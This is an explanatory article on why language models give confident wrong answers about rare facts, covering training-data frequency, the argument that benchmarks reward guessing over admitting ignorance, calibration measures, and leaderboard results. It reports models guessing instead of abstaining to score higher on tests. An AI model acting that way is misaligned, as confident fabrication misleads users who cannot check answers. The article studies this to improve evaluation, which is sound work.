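# Transparency and user trust when language models fail on rare topics

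## What is tail knowledge, and what does it mean to trust a model about it?

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next words, and in the process it stores many facts. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, but the models answer much more reliably about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. *Tail knowledge* means facts that appear rarely in a model's training text, such as those about little-known people, local rules or rare diseases, while *head knowledge* means facts that appear often. A wrong answer about the tail usually reads just like a right one. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points to a further difficulty: people ask a model about rare things precisely because they lack the knowledge to verify its answers.

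### How unevenly facts occur in training text

The terms "head" and "tail" describe the shape of a graph. If you count how often a large collection of text mentions each person, place or thing, and plot the counts from highest to lowest, the curve drops from a short, tall head into a very long, low tail. The classic form of this curve is named after the linguist George Zipf. In it, the second most common item occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Country names roughly follow this pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, which the model's developers have published. A small set, including the United States and France, appears very often, while the vast majority appear far less often.

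Countries are among the most written-about subjects, but the tail can include nearly all the subjects in a field. *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a set of test questions for language models, ranks the subjects in each field by popularity and adds up their popularity scores from the top. The subjects that make up the first third of the total are the head, those that make up the next third are the "torso", and the rest are the tail. When popularity is measured by votes on the film site IMDb, more than 99.9% of movies are in the tail.

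Votes are a stand-in for how often a subject appears in a model's training text. Most developers don't publish that text, so researchers usually estimate rarity from something they can see. *TailNLG* (2026) uses the number of statements about a subject in the public database Wikidata, which puts London and Google in the head and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the tail. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could check one such stand-in because they worked with a later OLMo model, whose training text of 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is published. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products and compared the counts with visits to the matching Wikipedia pages. The two rankings agreed well overall, with an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect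 agreement. Among the 200 least-mentioned subjects of each type, the correlation fell to 0.10.

Part of that fall comes from how the subjects were sampled and grouped. Sampling only the most and least mentioned subjects inflates the overall correlation, and looking within any group of similarly rare subjects lowers it because they vary less in popularity. Popularity therefore seems to distinguish head from tail quite well but to be a poor guide to how rare a tail subject is.

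A fact can also be rare when its subject is common. London is in the head by any count, but the rules on garden waste in one London borough are almost certainly in the tail. To learn that a person was born in a certain town, a model needs text that mentions the two together. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked every mention of more than seven million subjects in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for a football club, and trained small models on the result. Those models scored 66% on questions whose subject and answer often occur in the same passage, compared with 7.4% on questions in general.

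### Four kinds of tail

Badhe and colleagues note that tail knowledge has no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and they sort the field into four kinds according to what makes the facts scarce.

Tail knowledge in *language* is what people write in languages with little digital text, such as Amharic and Sepedi, where models do much worse than in English. Tail knowledge in *culture* covers topics that one part of the world writes about far less online than another. Models rank American holidays accurately but do substantially worse with important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. *Specialised fields* also have tails, so a model may do well on standard bar exam questions and still invent an answer about a local statute. The last kind involves *time*. It covers events after the training data ends and what the survey calls the "Forgotten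 Past", history that few modern web pages discuss.

These kinds overlap. A question in Sepedi about a municipal by-law involves at least three of them. Recent events fit the definition a little awkwardly, because an event after the end of training is missing from the training text altogether, and it may be the most discussed subject in the world when somebody asks about it. A topic that is rare in the training text can still be well known to the people it affects. The text may barely mention a by-law that every shopkeeper in a town knows by heart.

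### One rare question, and two ways to answer it

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of a tail question that is also the running example here: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? The series followed city police on patrol in Vancouver, Edmonton and elsewhere. It first aired in 1993 on KVOS-TV in Bellingham, Washington, just south of the Canadian border, and most of its viewers lived around Vancouver.

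The question is short and straightforward, and it has one right answer. The title it mentions is a stock police motto, so the words are common in English text, but the fact about the station hardly ever appears. If a chatbot named one of the big Seattle stations instead, few readers would suspect an error.

A model asked which station a series debuted on can answer in two ways. It can give a *parametric answer*, which comes from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, without any search or document. If it has access to tools, it can instead find a page about the series and take the station's name from it. Yona and colleagues distinguish these cases because a parametric answer depends on what training left in the parameters, whereas a search can reach facts that were never stored there. The user may see the same sentence either way, "The series debuted on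 KVOS-TV," but the searched answer can come with a page the user can open.

If the sentence names the wrong station and gives no sign that it may be wrong, it is a *confident error*. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for this case, though many writers use it for any false output. "Possibly a Seattle station, but I am not sure" would be just as false, but it would give the reader a reason to look further. The model could also *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

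### Trusting, doubting, checking and acting

Trusting a model's statement is different from acting on it, a distinction that research on automation made long before chatbots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines *trust* as an attitude and *reliance* as behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Operators may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

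Trust in a language model is how likely a user thinks the model is to be right, and reliance is whether the user acts on its answer. A user can have either without the other. For example, a pub quiz contestant who thinks the model's answer, the Seattle station, is probably wrong may still write it down because a blank scores nothing.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. With a chatbot, *overreliance* means acting on a wrong answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. Under these definitions, acting on a wrong answer is overreliance even if the source is usually reliable and trusting it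 was sensible. That is somewhat harsh on the user, but it lets experimenters count cases of each.

A reader can doubt an answer or check it before acting on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with false answers from chatbots and finds that researchers often conflate skepticism, verification and reliance. *Skepticism* means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and *verification* means comparing it with another source. Any of the three can occur without the others. A reader may doubt the Seattle station but use it anyway, or reject it on a hunch without finding out what is wrong with it. A reader may also try to check it and fail, which is why the review distinguishes attempted from successful verification. For example, streaming services carry the series under another title,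 *Under Arrest*, so someone who looks there for the original station could easily find nothing.

All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, six also examine verification, and only two examine skepticism. When people in these studies follow a wrong answer, the results often don't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not bother to check, or checked badly. This matters because a remedy for one of these problems would do little for the others.

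Blanchard and colleagues also describe two ways doubt can arise. Something in the answer may seem wrong because it is implausible, contradicts itself or clashes with what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that answers of a certain type, such as figures, citations or policy details, tend to contain errors. The first is of little use to someone who has never heard of *To Serve and Protect* and could not name a station in Washington State, so that reader has to rely on the second. None of the studies compared one type of content with another, so it is unclear whether knowing which types tend to contain errors makes people more careful.

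### Calibration and discrimination

A model could help by stating how sure it is. The usefulness of that statement depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure" are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, attaches "60% sure" to every answer, and gets six right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from the label whether the answer about the television station is right, because right and wrong answers carry the same label. Yona and colleagues make the same point using a constant confidence of 0.6.

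Researchers often measure discrimination with a figure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect separation. Three imagined models, each right on six questions out of ten, show how the two properties come apart:

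| Imagined model | Confidence it states | What turns out right | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of the first five, 2 of the others | Yes | 0.71 |
| C | 99% on six, 95% on four | All of the six, none of the four | No | 1.00 |

Model B is somewhat useful. A user who checks only the answers marked 40% will catch three of the four errors, which is roughly the low end of what Yona and colleagues report for real models on factual questions. Model C is very overconfident, and a user who takes its percentages at face value will accept every error. But a user who learns that "95%" from this model means "wrong" can use the same percentages to sort its answers perfectly. Relabelling can fix this kind of poor calibration, but it can't help model A, which gives users no way to tell its right answers from its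 wrong ones.

### What calibrated trust would ask of a user

Users can also have *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the model's real chance of being right on the question at hand. Lee and See divide this into three parts: trust should match what the system can do (which they also call calibration), change noticeably when the system's capability changes (resolution), and attach to the particular function and moment rather than to the system as a whole (specificity).

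Specificity is the hard part with rare facts. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 87 of 90 common questions and 3 of 10 rare ones. It is right 90% of the time overall, and a regular user may well arrive at that figure from experience. The user's trust is then correct on average, but it leads them to expect one error in the ten rare answers when there are seven. Like model A, this user gives every answer the same label.

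To do better, the user would have to recognise that KVOS-TV is a rare topic for the model, even though the question looks no harder than one about the capital of France, which the same chatbot answered correctly a minute earlier. It would help to know whether the answer came from the model's parameters or from a retrieved page, and to see a signal that appears more often when the model is wrong. The user would then have to lower their trust by about the right amount, and raise it again for the next ordinary question. Knowledge of the subject would make much of this unnecessary, but the user asking about the station lacks it.

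How much someone needs to trust an answer before acting on it depends on what is at stake, so they don't need to check everything. In a pub quiz, an answer with a 30% chance of being right is better than a blank, but even 90% is far too low for a drug dose.

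## How often do models get rare facts wrong, and why do they answer anyway?

A language model recalls a fact more reliably the more often that fact appeared in its training text. Researchers established this on models that are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about a quarter of the questions with around ten such documents and more than half of those with around ten thousand. To check whether obscure questions were harder for some other reason, the team removed some of the relevant documents and trained a new model. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents had supported.

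Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found the same pattern without access to training text. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects in Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. Models did much better on popular subjects. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the popular questions but hardly at all better on the unpopular ones. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

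The pessimism about size has held up less well than the link to frequency. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, reported a strong relationship between size and accuracy on its test of expert knowledge, at least among models whose parameters are public. The test's questions are hard, but nobody has counted how often their answers appear in training text, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the earlier ones.

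### Why training on text leads to wrong answers

Frequency helps explain which facts a model lacks, but not why it often answers anyway instead of declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because he was born in the autumn.

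Their argument begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. This produces a *base model*, which developers then train further to make a chatbot. Even if the text contains no false statements, a base model that predicts new text well will make errors. For example, an obituary will probably give a date of birth, so the model must assign some probability to dates, even for a person it has never encountered. When it generates text from those probabilities, it produces a date, and if it has no information about the person, the day and month will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. A base model could avoid errors by always producing "I don't know" or by reciting its training text word for word, but it would then be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards.

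The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others the model has never seen, even if it has memorised the ones it saw once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If you read 1,000 statements of people's birthdays and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, new names are still turning up often, and Turing's estimate is that about 200 of the next 1,000 statements will concern somebody new. With a 20% rate of once-seen facts, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

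Kalai and colleagues reach this floor by a more general route, which starts from an easier task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can serve as a judge in this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

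The term on the left is the share of the model's output that is false. On the right, err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share of statements the model misjudges when half are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays. If the model has no information about a fifth of all birthdays, it can only guess on those and misjudges about half of them, or about 10% of statements overall. Doubling that gives the same 20%.

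The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration in the probabilities a model assigns to text, not in the confidence it states to a user. It compares how much of the model's own output falls above the probability threshold with how much real text does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model can therefore escape the floor by being badly calibrated in this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model is easy to build. Their example is a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else and so never makes anything up. They therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all language models as is commonly claimed.

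Thinking for longer doesn't help a model produce a birthday that was never in its training text, though it can help with other errors, such as miscounting letters. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why tests reward a guess

Developers follow pretraining with *post-training*, which teaches the model to behave as an assistant and could in principle teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average. Developers compete on these scores, and a model that guesses will look better than an otherwise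 identical model that admits ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, under which an honest refusal may still score lower than a plausible answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

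They propose to put a *confidence threshold*, t, in the instructions to each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then answering is worth, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3), and 0.9 makes it cost 9. A threshold of zero is ordinary grading. The effect on a model's best strategy is large:

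| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

In the first column every answer is worth giving. In the last, only the answer with a 95% chance is.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that mainstream tests should adopt this approach. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds it. When the threshold is unstated, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does each suit a different threshold, so neither is better overall.

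Some existing scores penalise guessing only weakly. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions, and ranked models by F1. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The best model at the benchmark's release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100. By this formula, a further guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would have gained from any guess with better than a 28% chance.

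### Where the argument may fail

The theorem's minimum error rate applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from other knowledge. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary, but many rare facts are not. A Norwegian name makes a Norwegian birthplace likely, and a series about police in Vancouver was probably shown first by a station near Vancouver. A model that learns such patterns will make fewer errors than the theorem allows for arbitrary facts, and the errors it does make will be more plausible. For example, someone who knew only the region would probably make the sensible but incorrect guess that a large Seattle station was the first to show the Vancouver police series *To Serve and Protect*.

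The theorem's correction terms noticeably lower the guaranteed minimum error rate when the training set is small. With a 20% rate of facts seen only once, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 8% for a million training statements and 18% for 100 million. It approaches the well-known figure of 20% as the training set grows.

Other assumptions are more favorable to accuracy than conditions in practice. Real training text contains falsehoods and can express one fact in many ways, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual errors to exceed their minimum. The theorem also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. The researchers expect a mismatch to raise the error rate, although it could plausibly lower the rate for a chatbot whose users ask mostly about famous people.

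A larger gap is that the theorem's unavoidable errors come only from facts the model has never seen, since an ideal learner would remember the rest. BLOOM's accuracy was still rising as the number of relevant documents grew from ten to ten thousand, so real models evidently fail on many facts they have seen several times. The argument explains why some errors must remain after pretraining, but people encounter far more errors on rare subjects than that minimum.

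The floor also does not apply directly to the chatbots people use, because they have been through post-training and can abstain. For them, the argument rests on incentives. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is a survey of how tests are graded. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained under ordinary grading with one trained under their rule.

Results from the launch of one test in November 2025 give some indirect evidence that test rewards are not the only reason models guess. The test tells models not to guess and deducts points for wrong guesses, but models mostly did not become more cautious.

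### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built this test at Artificial Analysis and describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous, too similar or too easy. For example, it revised a vague question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer.

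The models have no tools, so they must answer from memory. Their instructions are to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

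Jackson and colleagues report three measures. If c is the number of correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, they are:

- **Accuracy**, c/(c+p+i+a), the share of all questions answered correctly.
- **Hallucination rate**, i/(p+i+a), the share answered wrongly among all those the model did not answer correctly.
- **Omniscience Index**, 100 × (c−i)/(c+p+i+a), which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common.

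The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, though readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a rate of 100%. A model that gets ten right and 45 wrong and declines the other 45 has a rate of only 50%, but it gives its user 45 false answers instead of ten. A model can also get a very low rate just by declining often. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

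The index corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. This is slightly at odds with an instruction to answer only if confident. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% would score lower on average by declining questions it had a 60% chance of getting right.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Despite the instruction, one model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of the questions wrong, more than it got right. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy and fewer wrong answers, had the best index, 4.8. These results fit the idea that training has given models a habit of guessing that a one-sentence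 instruction doesn't remove. They would also fit models that lacked any reliable sign of which answers were wrong, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

These error rates are not those of everyday use, because the system that wrote the questions kept the ones current models found challenging. The test selects for difficulty, not rarity, although facts that only a specialist would know are mostly rare in general text too. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern information first published in 2025, so few of the errors come from facts newer than the training data. An average over 42 topics can hide a topic on which a model nearly always fails.

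### More right answers, and more wrong ones

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows that a model can lead on accuracy and still mislead its users more than its rivals do. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of April 2026, it had the highest accuracy, 57%, and an index of 20. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports the model's hallucination rate as 85.5%.

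Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly, which leaves 43. It answered 85.5% of those 43 wrongly, or about 37. On the other six it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. Subtracting the 37 wrong from the 57 right gives 20, the published index. (The accuracy is for the model's highest reasoning setting and the hallucination rate for the next one down, but since the sum comes out right, the difference between the two settings must be small.)

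Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and an index of 26, which together imply an accuracy of about 46%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 20 wrongly and gave no full answer to about 35. It got about 11 fewer right than GPT-5.5 and about 17 fewer wrong.

For a reader deciding whether to believe an answer, Claude Opus 4.7's advantage over GPT-5.5 is much smaller than their hallucination rates of 36% and 86% suggest. Of the answers that were either fully right or wrong, about 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's were wrong, compared with about 39% of GPT-5.5's. A reader who accepted every definite answer from Claude Opus 4.7, the more cautious model, would still have been misled nearly a third of the time on these questions.

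Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does none, as in the pub quiz, GPT-5.5 is the better choice because it gets more questions right. Once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about two-thirds of the credit for a right one, Claude Opus 4.7 is the better choice. At the 3-point penalty that goes with a threshold of 0.75, both do worse than a model that declines every question. GPT-5.5 would score about −53 per 100 questions and Claude Opus 4.7 about −13. The models' instructions didn't mention such a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if it had been included.

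Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on the same leaderboard, suggests that a developer does not have to choose between knowledge and caution. Its index of 33 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it got about 55% of questions right, almost as many as GPT-5.5, and about 22% wrong, almost as few as Claude Opus 4.7.

### What has changed since

The best accuracy on the original questions rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026. By 5 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The highest index by then was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

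The two models reached almost the same index in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Its right answers rose from 65.4% to 67.2% of all questions, but by the same arithmetic its wrong answers also rose, from about 22% to 24%, which left the index unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, without any loss of accuracy.

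Artificial Analysis then replaced the test with version 1.1, released in October 2026 and described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The new version has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that most models could now answer, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. Some answers marked wrong in the first version may therefore have been reasonable answers to faulty questions. The company also changed the grading model and renamed the index the Net Score. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because the easy questions are gone.

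On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all questions, so they show the results as a user would encounter them. Where Artificial Analysis published only two of the three measures, the remaining figures are calculated from those two. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are the roughest because its index and hallucination rate come from different reasoning settings.

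| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index or Net Score | Wrong among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original version* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 | 26% |
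| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 44 | 23% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon differs from every model above it in the table. It answered about one question in 20 wrongly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered more than one in five wrongly on the same test. When Gemini gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time. If each mistake lost 3 points, Gemini would still score about 45 points per 100 questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 would score about two. If each mistake lost 9 points, Gemini would stay above zero and Claude Fable 5.1 would fall far below it. Confident errors on hard questions are evidently much less inevitable than the launch results made them look.

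Artificial Analysis has also moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding hallucination, so guessing can lower a model's score. But a further 10% still comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam in which models give a confidence score but earn points only for correct answers.

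Caution can also leave users without an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions, and it got fewer right than Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious, and its low hallucination rate and absence from the top three Net Scores imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A user who asks such a model about *To Serve and Protect* is less likely to be given the wrong station but more likely to be given none.

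## Why can't users tell in advance which questions will fail?

If users knew which questions a model was likely to get wrong, they could check those answers and accept the rest. Most people form some idea of what a chatbot is good at from the answers they have seen, what they find hard themselves, and how obscure a question seems. Each of these cues is somewhat informative, but none works well for rare facts.

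### Generalising from a few answers

Users can't try a model on every question, so they judge it on a few and guess at the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They showed each participant a question from a standard test of language models and asked how likely a model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and moral philosophy to logic puzzles.

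When the researchers paired questions at random, the second question didn't change most participants' estimates, so the team used a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. BERT, a small language model that the team trained on the responses, predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether a participant would revise an estimate. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect people's view of a model's arithmetic.

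People seem to generalise between questions that look related, as they would with a human expert, but a model that answers one question correctly may fail a similar one. For example, participants saw that Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, had correctly worked out which position a footballer named Claire was playing after some swaps. They became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question about her teammate Alice, but it got that question wrong.

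A more capable model can be less useful if users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and get only right answers. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may assume that it can do all mathematics. If that user's questions are split equally among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

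It is less clear how much this matters with real models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models the test questions and used BERT to estimate how strongly people would expect each answer to be right. If b is that expectation, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

$$yb + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The score gives credit for confidence when an answer is right and for doubt when it is wrong. The weight α is higher for a user who loses more from mistakes. An α of 1 suits a user who will use a model when it seems at least 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits one who requires 99%. The researchers scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the lowest, 0.466. At the 99% threshold the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

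The claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences rests on this reversal. But the gap is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and people's expectations were estimated with BERT. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have put the chance of those answers being right at just over 60% on average, whichever model produced them.

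Each estimate followed a single answer from a model, but some older evidence suggests that longer experience doesn't help much. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

These experiments didn't compare rare facts with common ones, but users seem prone to the same mistake with rare facts. Two questions can look closely related even though one is about a very common fact and the other about a very rare one. A user who has seen a chatbot correctly name the original broadcasters of twenty famous series has some reason to trust it on another, but those successes are little evidence that it will be right about an obscure series such as *To Serve and Protect*.

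### Judging by what people find hard

People also tend to expect a model to struggle with the same problems they would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's results did not correlate with how many people had failed each problem. In a separate experiment, 911 participants who earned money for accurate predictions still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found hard. As problems got harder for people, these participants' expectations fell about half as steeply as those of 222 participants who predicted another person's results.

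Assuming that others would choose as we do works better for predicting people than for predicting AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested this with choices rather than facts. Participants projected their own choices onto a generative AI about as much as onto other people, but their average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and mathematics is only one subject. In a wider test, how hard people expected a question to be was a fairly good guide to whether a model would answer it correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. Each kind of task had a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations,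 such as the number of letters in an anagram. Accuracy fell for nearly every model as difficulty rose.

Models failed even on easy questions, where users would expect them to be reliable. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it still made mistakes on easy ones. Science was the one exception, where it was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers. They found that models made few errors and people missed few of them only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. Users could therefore use how hard a question is for humans as a rough guide to how likely a model was to fail, but there was no level of difficulty below which they could stop checking.

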